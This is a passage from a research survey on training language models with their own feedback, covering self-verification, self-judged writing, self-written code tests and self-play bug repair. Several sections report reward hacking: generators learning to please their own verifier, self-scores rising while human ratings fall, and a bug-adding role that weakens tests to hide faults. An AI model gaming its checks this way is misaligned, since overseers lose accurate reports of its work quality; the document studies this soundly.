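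On competition problems that Qwen3-8B solved less than 20% of the time, final accuracy was 27.4% with the trained checker and 20.6% with the untrained one. On problems the model had failed in all 32 initial attempts, the trained checker brought accuracy to 5.5%. The abstract says that accuracy on hard math roughly doubled, which can only apply to this last group. The gains were larger in science, where accuracy on the hardest questions was 21.0% with the trained checker, 2.1% with an untrained one and 1.5% with no checking.

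The generator stayed the same in these comparisons, so they support the view that a better verifier produces a larger gain. However, training changed both the verifier's verdicts and its critiques, and rewarding correct verdicts alone helped only slightly. When the verifier was untrained, its scores rose from round to round while accuracy stagnated, so the generator was learning within a single conversation to produce answers that the verifier scored higher.

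Revision also beat sampling the same number of fresh answers and keeping one that the checker accepted, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement. However, a generator already trained with reinforcement learning against an answer key did better with fresh answers, because it had learned to get the first attempt right but not to use feedback.

Wu and Raghunathan then trained that generator further, with critiques between its attempts and a reward for a correct final answer. Accuracy on the first attempt, before any critique, rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with the trained checker, and to 29.8% when the generator criticized itself and training used no reference solutions. The gap was larger after 20 rounds of revision, when accuracy was 43.3% with the trained checker and 39.4% with self-criticism. Most of the improvement therefore did not need reference solutions, but both versions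 still used an answer key to compute the reward.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, relied on human grades instead. Their model writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which can't be graded against an answer key. Experts scored a sample of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers trained a verifier to predict those scores. But the verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws, so experts also graded its critiques, and the researchers trained a "meta-verifier" to judge whether the faults in a critique were real. The average quality of the critiques, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the verifier had been trained to get high scores from the meta-verifier.

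Before further training, the proof generator tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The researchers therefore rewarded it for honest self-assessment as well as for good proofs. For a response in the required format, the reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m,$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the generator gives itself, and $m$ is the meta-verifier's score for the generator's self-critique. A worthless proof earns nothing if the generator calls it perfect, but 0.24 if the generator gives it 0 and describes its faults accurately. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

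Human graders became less necessary. In the last two rounds of training, the verifier examined each new proof many times, and repeated meta-verification checked whether the faults it reported were real. A proof received a low score if enough critiques were confirmed and a perfect score if none were. Unclear cases could be discarded. The researchers report that these labels agreed well with expert judgment.

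The final model checked and revised its own proofs and solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results do not depend on the model's own grading. The search took a lot of compute, with 64 initial proofs per problem, 64 critiques of each, and up to 16 rounds of revision. The model received no outside feedback at that stage, but its training in judging proofs had started with expert grades.

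### Training without an answer key

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a model can get without such help. The model received Knights and Knaves puzzles without solutions. In these puzzles, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is who from their statements. The model wrote several answers and judged each one repeatedly, and an answer counted as good or bad only if a large enough share of the verdicts agreed. Training then made the good answers more likely relative to the bad ones.

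In another version, the model critiqued and revised its own answers. Each training pair consisted of a draft that the model rejected and a revision that it accepted. The researchers trained Gemma 3 models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with up to eight.

| Training signal | 1B model (%) | 4B model (%) | 12B model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.8 | 31.0 | 47.5 |
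| Own verdicts, best threshold | 8.4 | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Own critiques and revisions | 7.8 | 42.2 | 52.8 |
| Answer key | 12.5 | 46.6 | 53.6 |

The benefit depended strongly on model size. The 12-billion-parameter model scored within a point of what training with the answer key achieved. The smallest model gained almost nothing, and three of the four agreement thresholds made it worse. Qi and colleagues report that small models often turned correct solutions into wrong ones during revision.

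Repeating the process brought diminishing returns. When the 4B model trained on its own verdicts, its accuracy was 40.7% after one round, at most 43.3% after two and 44.1% after three. When the second round used the answer key instead, accuracy reached 53.2%. Moving from easier to harder puzzles between rounds raised accuracy without the key to 44.8%, but someone had to sort the puzzles by difficulty.

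Qi and colleagues report that self-judged training left the 4B model 8 to 13 points behind answer-key training. The 13-point figure compares one round of self-judged training to two rounds that used the key. With equal amounts of training, the gap was about 6 points after one round and 8.5 points with the two-stage schedule. These figures slightly favor self-judgment, because picking the best threshold requires knowing the test results.

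Pass@1 improved but pass@32 barely changed, which fits the sharpening account. Gains were much smaller with a broad set of reasoning prompts that included proofs and open science questions. The 4B model rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH-500 and did not improve on GSM8K. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model could not reliably judge open-ended solutions, though the mismatch between training and test problems may also have contributed.

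He and colleagues obtained a steadier improvement on Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target and checks its own expressions. Training this way on 4,000 puzzles worked much better than training with a confidence reward for both Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own checking. Their accuracy then recovered, and the share of truly correct expressions rose throughout.

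The paper is unclear about whether the model or a separate program computed the reward. In one sentence, the researchers say they used a program with access to the true result "for reward score computation". Elsewhere they call the model's own verdict the reward used during training, and they track how often it matches the program's verdict. The two would always match if the program had supplied the reward. The most plausible reading is that the model's verdicts served as the reward during training, while the researchers used the program to measure progress and to supply the reward in a separate comparison run.

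On that reading, no correct answers entered the reward, but He and colleagues did tell the model how to check. One prompt listed four conditions, such as using each number exactly once. A longer one also told the model not to solve the puzzle itself, to reject anything that was not a valid arithmetic expression, and to calculate the result. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B learned only with the longer prompt. The version already trained to follow instructions improved with both, from just over 60% to more than 80%. The researchers did not test which part of the longer prompt made the difference. Someone without an answer key would have had trouble noticing that the shorter prompt had failed, since the model's own judgments would have been the only measure of success.

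## Scoring open-ended writing without a right answer

When a model writes an email, a story or a piece of health advice, it can learn from scores that it gives its own responses. No test can check these responses the way one can check whether an arithmetic expression equals its target, and they have no final answer that could be chosen by majority vote.

### From scores to training pairs

In each round, the model scores several of its own responses to each prompt against written criteria, often more than once. A program averages the scores and pairs the highest-scoring response (preferred) with the lowest-scoring one (rejected), discarding ties. Training on the pairs commonly uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one by minimizing

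$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)\right].$$

Here $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the preferred and rejected responses to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from the start of the round. Each fraction shows how much more or less likely a response has become since then. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ scales the difference. At the start, both fractions are 1 and the loss is 0.693. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the probability of the preferred response and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.626.

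The formula uses only which response scored higher, not the scores themselves, so a pair scored 5 and 1 counts as much as a pair scored 4.3 and 4.2. If a judge adds the same bonus to everything the model writes, the bonus has no effect on training, but a judge that slightly favors long responses can teach the model to write longer ones.

### Win rates and response length

Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written responses and 1,630 examples of how to score a response. The model then wrote four responses per prompt and scored each one three times, giving up to five points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. They then trained the model with two rounds of DPO.

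*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) applied the method to Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four rounds, with two changes. The first controls length by marking the shortest response that scores near the top as preferred and the longest that scores near the bottom as rejected. The second has the model act as a "meta-judge", which compares two of its own judgments of the same response and picks the more accurate one. The model is then trained to judge using those choices.

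The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's responses to GPT-4 Turbo's on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2. "Before" refers to the model after it was fine-tuned on human data but not yet trained on its own scores.

| Method | Win rate before (%) | Win rate after (%) | Length before (characters) | Length after (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own scores, Llama 2 70B | 9.9 | 20.4 | 1,092 | 2,552 |
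| Own scores with length control, Llama 3 8B | 25.1 | 35.4 | 1,943 | 2,005 |
| Length control and meta-judge, Llama 3 8B | 25.1 | 39.5 | 1,943 | 2,003 |

Length could explain much of the gain in the first row. In one comparison, Meta-Rewarding varied only the strength of the length control in the final round without a meta-judge. Responses averaging 2,063 characters won 36.1% of the time and those averaging 1,806 won 32.0%, so responses that were 14% longer won about 4 percentage points more often. After a statistical correction for length, the longer responses did about a point worse. The Llama 2 model's responses more than doubled in length, but the Llama 3 models gained 10 to 14 points while their responses stayed almost the same length, so length cannot be the whole explanation.

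The models may have learned to suit GPT-4's taste, which is harder to rule out. Yuan and colleagues also compared responses themselves, without knowing which model wrote them, and again found larger improvements in later rounds. But they used only 50 prompts, and the longer responses may have appealed to them too.

The judge was far from reliable. On pairs of responses from the original Llama 3 model, the final Meta-Rewarding judge agreed with GPT-4 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement was 64.5% when the judge picked the best and worst of seven responses, which is closer to how training uses it. A model can apparently still learn from a weak signal over thousands of pairs, as it can in mathematics when the errors are unrelated.

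Training the judge also had the side effect of raising its scores. After one round, the meta-judge chose the judgment with the higher score 98% of the time, up from 63%. After two rounds, the average score had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left less room to tell good responses from better ones. The judge's agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the gain did not last.

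### Self-preference and shared taste

A judge shows self-preference when it favors its own text more than the quality justifies. Average scores can't establish this, because the judge may be generous to everyone or its text may be better. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, therefore used criteria that a program can check. They measured how often a judge marked a failed criterion as met, then divided the rate for the judge's own outputs by the rate for unrelated models' outputs. If a judge wrongly passes 12% of the criteria its own outputs fail and 8% of those that unrelated models' outputs fail, the ratio is 1.5.

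On programming problems, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close to 1 for several other models. GPT-5's ratio was so high partly because its verdicts were 97% accurate. It rarely passed other models' failing code, so even a modest number of mistakes about its own code produced a large ratio.

Some of this self-preference probably comes from the model failing to notice its own mistakes rather than from favoritism. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that much of strong models' preference for their own answers was justified because the answers were better. The harmful part persisted mainly on tasks that the judge did badly. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) compared judges' votes for their own answers with their votes for another model's answers, and found that only 51% of the earlier examples of self-preference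 remained statistically significant.

Pombal and colleagues also tested subjective criteria, using a set of health conversations called HealthBench. After they adjusted for GPT-5's general leniency, it scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five models did. Self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication than for those about accuracy.

Models may also favor model-written text in general. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of the same products, research papers and films. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Apart from this shared preference for model-written text, the models favored their own text by 1.9 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from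 zero. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin runs a company with a commercial interest in the question, although the underlying data are public.

When a model trains on its own scores, a preference for features typical of model writing is a bigger problem than a fixed bonus for its own text. Both responses in a training pair come from the same model, so the fixed bonus cancels out, but the preference still affects the comparison if one response has more of those features. A different model used for the final evaluation may share that preference, so GPT-4's judgments are not an independent check on the win rates above.

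Human ratings are a better check. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected ratings of 100 human-written and 100 AI-written short stories on a five-point scale. People rated the two groups about equally novel (3.03 for the human-written stories and 3.18 for the AI-written ones), while a language model gave them 4.20 and 4.90. On the human-written stories, the model's scores for surprise were almost uncorrelated with people's.

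The model also gave every AI-written story a perfect 5 for creativity, originality and four other qualities. A judge like this could not train a model to write more creative stories, because it would give any two of that model's stories the same score.

### Rising scores without better writing

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, showed that a model's scores for its own writing can stay high while human ratings fall, even without any training. They had GPT-3.5 alternate between judging and rewriting personal essays from college applications for five rounds. Three people then rated each version using the same rubric, without seeing the others. GPT-3.5's scores stayed high through the last round, but the human ratings fell. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

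Self-preference alone can't explain this, because a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 given one essay at a time scored close to the human ratings. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the judge and the writer were given different numbers of earlier drafts. Sharing the same history seems to have led both to misread the rubric in the same way. A simple precaution would be to have the judge score each draft without the conversation that produced it. GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and people's ratings of its later drafts rose. However, the experiment started from only 23 essays, and both models are now old.

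*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found a similar effect when training a newer model, Gemma-3-12B, on grade-school mathematics, where an answer key can replace human raters. After one round of training on its own verdicts, the model approved many more of its answers in three of five runs. In one of those runs, the approval rate rose from 65% to 81%, while accuracy stayed at about 24%. A judge from another model family also accepted more wrong answers after training, so the persuasiveness the model had learned was not specific to its own judge.

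When another model solved each problem before seeing the answer, approval stayed in line with accuracy, but accuracy still did not improve. Writing has no equivalent safeguard, because a judge learns little about the quality of a story by first writing its own.

### Rubrics and trained critics

Written criteria can make a judgment more specific. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) traces the use of such criteria as a reward to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method. In that method, a language model critiques and revises responses using a fixed list of principles, and the results train a separate reward model. Newer methods use a rubric written for each prompt, with yes-or-no criteria such as whether a medical answer mentions a particular warning sign. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response satisfies.

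Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using a separate model to check its answers against a rubric. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker in medicine, a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger checker, this figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

Even so, more accurate checking did not guarantee better answers. In the medical run with the strong checker, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without them. The trained model's answers had become more complete but also wordier and less factually accurate. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, and little penalized errors or padding. The panel consisted of AI models rather than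 people, but the result does show that a checker can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers.

The total score can also hide losses on individual criteria. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found that scores on some aspects of quality fell as the total rose. Comparing responses separately on each aspect made training more stable.

The model's own probabilities can indicate when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those responses fell when the rubric was removed. This difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without having the rubric in its prompt. With the weak checker, the difference stopped shrinking at about the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising.

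Another option is to train a critic to suit the writer it advises. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-8B as a critic and another as a writer. The critic writes four critiques of each draft, and the writer produces a revision from each critique. A larger model, gpt-oss-120B, scores each critique on whether it found a real weakness, whether the writer acted on it, and whether that aspect of the draft improved. These scores are used to train the critic, and successful revisions, paired with their drafts, are used to train the writer through DPO.

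The content of the critiques mattered. On WritingBench, which scores writing quality out of 100, drafts averaged 72.3. Revising without a critique raised the average by 1.0 points, revising with a critique of someone else's draft raised it by 0.6, and revising with a critique of the draft being revised raised it by 2.8.

After training, the writer's first drafts averaged 76.0 with a critic trained once and 76.7 when the critic and writer trained in alternation. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, human raters preferred the writer trained in alternation 36 times and the other 5 times, a much clearer difference than the 0.7-point gap in scores. AI feedback can therefore improve writing in ways that people notice, but the verdicts behind this improvement came from a much larger model.

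### Recognizing good writing

A model may still be able to improve its writing with its own judgments, because it may recognize better writing than it usually produces. When Yuan and colleagues tested their model as a judge of human-written responses, it ranked 78.7% of pairs the way people had. After two rounds of training on its own scores, this rose to 81.7%, without any new human examples of scoring.

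Model judges are sometimes right to prefer model-written text, since human readers may prefer it too. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Opus-4.8 and GPT-5.6-sol preferred model-written sections of research papers to the experts' originals in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. The researchers treated this as a failure and tuned rubrics on expert writing until the originals scored higher. But in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), human raters tended to prefer scientific passages that a language model had revised, especially for clarity and excitement, although they still chose many of the originals.

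Disagreement among people makes the gap hard to measure. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), an AI judge's scores correlated with the average of three human raters at only 0.17 on outreach messages and 0.16 on invented acronyms. Correlations this low may mean that the judge is poor or that the raters disagreed with one another.

People may agree about large differences in quality but disagree about small ones. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers scored Korean essays, and all three gave every model a higher average score than the students, but they disagreed about which model wrote best. A model that trains on its own scores has to make even finer distinctions, between several of its own responses to the same prompt.

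## Running code against self-written tests

A program, unlike a story, can be checked by running it. Each test a model writes for its program pairs an input with an expected output. Running the program shows whether it produces that output, but the expected output itself may be wrong, because the model may have misread the task or miscalculated when it wrote the test.

A correct test can also be too weak. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that must return a sorted list without changing the original. A test that checks only the order of the result will pass a program that rearranges the original list, even if the test runs every line. Tests can be too strict as well. If the task allows tied items in either order, a test that expects one order rejects correct programs.

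The share of correct tests varies widely. *Aligning Requirement for Large Language Model's Code Generation* (2025) reports averages of 60% to 73% across several models and benchmarks. *CoSPlay* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that only 14.6% of the tests Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote for four sets of harder problems were correct.

### When code and tests share a mistake

Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list, so the answer for [9, 9, 4] is 4. A model writes four programs and three tests. Programs A and B are correct, but C and D count duplicates separately and return 9. Two of the tests contain the same mistake.

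| Program | [9, 9, 4] gives 4 (correct test) | [5, 5, 3] gives 5 (wrong test) | [7, 2, 7] gives 7 (wrong test) | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | pass | fail | fail | 1 |
| B (correct) | pass | fail | fail | 1 |
| C (wrong) | fail | pass | pass | 2 |
| D (wrong) | fail | pass | pass | 2 |

All twelve results are accurate, yet picking the program that passes the most tests would give C or D. *ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares this rule with two that also consider how programs and tests agree.

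CodeT groups programs that pass exactly the same tests and picks the group with the strongest agreement. If agreement is measured as the number of programs times the number of tests they pass, A and B together score 2 and C and D together score 4, so CodeT also picks the wrong group. It does better when correct programs are common. With five correct programs instead of two, their group would score 5 and win, while ranking programs only by the number of tests passed would still put C and D first.

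A Bayesian method called B4 scores different guesses about which programs and tests are correct by how well each guess fits the results. One of its starting assumptions is that wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests. The table contains four such passes if A and B are the correct programs, but only two if C and D are. On this assumption alone, B4 also ranks the misreading higher.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, work out when counting passes favors correct programs. Let $a$ be the share of tests that are correct, $w_1$ the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and $w_0$ the chance that it passes a wrong one. They assume that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. Its average lead per test is then

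$$\mu = a(1-w_1) - (1-a)\,w_0.$$

If $\mu$ is positive, adding independent tests makes a correct program more likely to outscore a wrong one. $\mu$ can be positive even when most of the tests are wrong, as long as wrong programs rarely pass those tests. With 30% correct tests, $w_1 = 0.2$ and $w_0 = 0.05$, the correct program leads by an average of about 0.2 passes per test. In the table, $w_0$ is 1 and $\mu$ is −1/3, so more tests of the same kind would make the wrong choice more likely.

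This may explain why the tests in Hu and colleagues' experiment were still somewhat useful even though only 14.6% of them were correct. Choosing the program that passed the most tests out of 16 gave 22.1% accuracy, compared with 19.0% for a single program.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) provide direct evidence that mistakes in code carry over into tests. They collected programs with errors that were fairly hard to catch and had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write tests for them. Tests written from the task description in a new conversation caught 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code. Having the models reason step by step or review their own tests did not close the gap.

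The tests written after the code covered about as many lines and often triggered the faulty behavior at least as frequently. This suggests the models chose useful inputs but tended to use the program's wrong output as the expected answer. Writing the tests in a separate conversation is therefore an easy precaution, although it doesn't help if the model misreads the problem the same way both times.

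### Training the coder and the tester together

ZeroCoder, the method that Fan and colleagues introduced in April 2026, trains one model to write both programs and tests. The model receives programming problems without solutions or tests, and training works as follows:

1. The model writes eight programs and eight tests for a problem.
2. A computer runs every program on every test, which produces a passing matrix like the table above.
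3. A selection rule, such as CodeT, picks the programs that seem most likely to be correct.
4. Each selected program earns a reward of 1, and every other program earns 0.
5. Each test earns a reward based on one randomly chosen program from the selected set.

The reward for a test is

$$r_{\text{test}} = r_{\text{agree}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{mutant}} + r_{\text{format}}.$$

The agreement term is 1 if the selected program passes the test. The format term subtracts 1 if the test cannot run. On their own, these terms would reward a test that accepts everything, so the mutation term favors tests that detect small errors. A tool makes altered copies of the selected program, called mutants, for example by changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to". The mutation term is the share of mutants that the test rejects. Its weight, $\lambda$, rises from 1 to 1.5 during training, so the model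 first learns to write valid tests and then more demanding ones.

The formula as printed is flawed because a test that rejects every program would earn $\lambda$, at least as much as a test that accepts every program. The results suggest that the software did not count such rejections. Before training, about 82% of one small model's tests on the LiveCodeBench benchmark were wrong, yet its mutation score, which has the same printed formula, was only 3%.

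The model learns little from problems on which all programs and tests behave alike. Before training, Fan and colleagues therefore compute each matrix's rank, which is the number of independent patterns of passes and failures it contains. A matrix of only passes has rank 1, and a matrix of only failures has rank 0. Keeping only problems with a rank of at least 2 reduced the training set from 5,000 problems to between about 1,000 and 1,400, depending on the model. This filter detects disagreement but doesn't check which programs or tests are correct. The table above has rank 2, so its problem would be kept. If the selection rule then chose program C, the tests that share its mistake would receive full marks for agreement.

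A selection rule's assumptions may also fit the model well at the start of training but not later, which Fan and colleagues call selector drift. They found that with fixed rules, the share of selected programs that failed the official tests fluctuated and sometimes rose. To correct the drift, before each training step they try 80 settings of B4 on ten problems with known solutions and tests, then use the setting that selects best. This takes 2% of the training time.

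The table shows the average coding score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on programs outside the training set.

| Training | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7 |
| Coder only, fixed self-written tests | 31.1 |
| Coder only, new self-written tests | 32.9 |
| ZeroCoder, most passes | 35.1 |
| ZeroCoder, CodeT | 36.3 |
| ZeroCoder, B4 (two settings) | 39.8 and 36.3 |
| ZeroCoder, B4 recalibrated on ten labeled problems | 42.2 |
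| Correct solutions and tests | 43.2 |

The best version without labels improved the model by 14.5% in relative terms, or about 5 points. The version with ten labeled problems improved it by 21.6% and scored within a point of a model trained with correct solutions and tests. The ten problems also supplied some correct rewards, but that cannot explain the improvement, because the fixed rules reached only 35.0% to 37.4% with the same ten problems.

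The result without labels is less certain. Three of the four fixed rules gained less than 2 points, and finding the best one required checking against correct answers. Adding the ten labeled problems to the best fixed rule lowered its score from 39.8% to 37.1%. Correct labels should not lower the score, so differences of 2 or 3 points may be due to chance. Two of the six scores in the average also come from only 60 problems each.

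Better tests seem to matter. Without the mutation term, the recalibrated version scored 35.3% instead of 42.2%, and two other models also did worse. The comparison with training only the coder is harder to interpret because those runs rewarded a program only if it passed every test, so one wrong test was enough to reject a correct program. If eight tests are each correct 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all eight are correct only 17% of the time. ZeroCoder's advantage may come partly from its less strict selection rules.

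### Where the correct answers enter

Methods that sound alike can use very different amounts of outside supervision. CURE, a training method from Wang, Yang and colleagues, uses correct tests but doesn't need correct programs. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) includes a self-play baseline in which one model writes both code and tests, but the setup appears to use correct programs to check the tests.

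| Method | Trains the model | Outside supervision |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroCoder | Yes | None, or ten labeled problems |
| CURE | Yes | Correct tests for 4,500 problems |
| Code-A1's self-play baseline | Yes | Apparently a correct program for each problem |
| CoSPlay | No | None |

In CURE, a program's reward is the number of correct tests it passes, and the model's own tests are rewarded separately. A test that accepts every correct program earns a point for each wrong program it rejects, while a test that rejects any correct program loses a point for each wrong program it accepts. Because the programs' rewards don't depend on the model's own tests, the main training loop is not self-generated feedback in the strict sense. CURE improved coding accuracy by 5.3% and the accuracy of choosing the best of 16 programs by 9.0%. In a later experiment, the researchers used the trained tester in place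 of correct tests to train other models and reported competitive gains.

The self-play baseline in *Code-A1* did as well as training on human-written tests. For the 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose from 68.35% to 70.39% with self-play and to 70.37% with human-written tests. But in the paper's main method, a correct program supplies the right output whenever the model gets it wrong. If the self-play baseline does the same, the model contributes little more than the choice of test inputs.

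That main method uses separate models with opposing goals. The coder is rewarded for passing tests, and the tester is rewarded for writing valid tests that the coder fails. The tester can see the code because it has no incentive to write easy tests. A single model with the same access could write easy tests for itself, since its reward for passing them would offset the penalty for weak testing. Hiding the code from the separate tester lowered the smallest model's average coding score from 57.0% to 55.0%.

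This result probably differs from the finding that seeing faulty code makes tests worse because Konstantinou and colleagues had the model supply the expected outputs, while Code-A1 corrects them with a known solution. Seeing a program can help a model find inputs that expose the program's bugs, but it can also mislead the model about the correct outputs.

Hu and colleagues try to improve both programs and tests without training the model or giving it correct answers. Their method, CoSPlay, has the model list possible solutions and ways they might fail, then write 16 programs and 16 test inputs. The model works out each expected output four times, and CoSPlay keeps a test only if at least three answers agree. For up to five rounds, the model replaces suspicious or uninformative tests and repairs programs that fail a widely passed test. If several programs still tie, CoSPlay runs them on new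 inputs and favors the largest group with matching outputs.

This raised the share of correct tests from 14.6% to 78.3%, and accuracy from 22.1% to 33.2%. CURE's trained model of the same size scored 32.9%. CodeT's selection rule, applied to the original programs and tests, gave only 22.9% accuracy, so improving the tests and programs helped much more than improving how programs were chosen.

CoSPlay can still discard the most useful tests. If every program shares a mistake, none will pass a correct test that exposes it, and the method eventually replaces that test. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a test no program passes may be valid, but treat it as more likely to be wrong. They also expect little benefit if a model is too weak to write informative tests or already so strong that few errors remain. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, improved only from 65.7% to 68.2% overall, although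 it gained more than 10 points on the hardest benchmark.

### Tasks with answers from the computer

A model can avoid misreading a task if the program itself defines the task. In Absolute Zero, a 2025 method by Zhao and colleagues, a model makes up its own programming exercises and learns by solving them. For example, it might write a short program and an input, then try to predict the output. Running the program gives the correct answer, even if the program is pointless or does something the model did not intend.

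Hu and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote correct programs 10.2% of the time, compared with 3.0% for the original model. But a version of the original given ordinary training in following instructions reached 20.0%, so some of the gain may come from better formatting.

The exercises also limit what the model can learn. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, point out that someone who interacts only with a Python interpreter could learn every detail of Python but not what large software projects contain. They instead had a 32-billion-parameter model add bugs to real projects and repair them.

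In the bug-adding role, the model changes the code so that some passing tests fail, then removes or weakens tests to hide the bug. A program checks that both steps worked. In the repair role, the same model is given the requirements that the removed or weakened tests used to check and tries to satisfy them. The program restores the original test files before grading the repair, so the model cannot succeed by editing them.

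If a share $s$ of repair attempts succeeds, a valid bug earns

$$r = \begin{cases} -0.8 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1,\\ 1-1.8s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The model receives a reward of 0.775 for creating a bug that it later fixes in one of eight attempts, and 0.1 for one that it fixes half the time. This is meant to encourage difficult but solvable bugs, but simply rewarding every valid bug worked almost as well. The instructions for creating bugs mattered more. When the model was asked for bugs without further guidance, it mostly made trivial one-line changes. Telling it to remove larger pieces of code and undo past changes produced better training.

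The model improved by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It also outperformed a model trained on the same projects with human-written problem descriptions and tests. The self-testing model creates its own exercises, but the standard of correctness comes largely from outside it. People wrote the original code and its tests, and the original code shows that a correct repair exists.

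*SWE-growth* (2026) relies on even more outside help. It adds a frozen teacher model that attempts the same repairs, and it prepares the bug-adding model with examples based on real problems and developers' fixes.

### Repairing a program or writing another

The results of running a program can also guide a revision, but repair takes computation that could go toward new attempts. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) compared repair with new attempts, using tests that came with each task. When a program failed, a model used the error message to explain what had gone wrong, and the explanation guided the repair. With equal computation, sampling new programs often worked as well as repair or better, especially when little computation was available. Better explanations made repair much more effective.

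Repair does better in more recent results, although writing new programs from scratch remains a strong alternative. In Cupiał and colleagues' programming tests, critiques informed by running the code worked better than retrying alone. CoSPlay also outperformed other methods that work without correct tests and use similar amounts of computation, and removing its repair step lowered accuracy. On one of the easier benchmarks, however, a 14-billion-parameter model did better by choosing from 256 independent programs than by using CoSPlay. Repair seems most useful on problems where more samples rarely produce a correct program.

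### Formal proofs

Tests check a program only on particular inputs, but a formal proof can establish that a statement holds in every case. In a proof language such as Lean, a computer checks each step against fixed rules, whereas a verifier trained to grade proofs in ordinary language has to judge whether an argument is convincing.

The theorem statement can still be wrong. Suppose a model proving a theorem about triangles accidentally requires one side to be longer than the other two combined. No such triangle exists, so any conclusion about it is trivially true, and Lean will accept the proof. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) reports a similar limit for programs, where a person is still needed to write a correct specification.

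In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities checked separately that the Lean proof was valid and that it proved a statement experts had already vetted, before certifying it in November 2026. A model can train on its own proofs of vetted statements without being rewarded for invalid proofs. If the model also translates the statements into Lean, it can earn the same reward by proving an easier theorem than the one people meant.

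## Checking answers about images

A model can run its code to see whether it works, but it has no equivalent test for an answer about an image. A vision-language model has to check that answer using the same components that produced it.

### From pixels to words

*On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis, 2026) describes the usual design of these models. An encoder turns the picture into a sequence of visual tokens, each a list of numbers. An adapter converts these into the form the language model uses for words, and may also compress them. In the Qwen models, it reduces the number of visual tokens to a quarter. The language model then processes the visual tokens together with the question and generates an answer.

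An answer can go wrong in three places:

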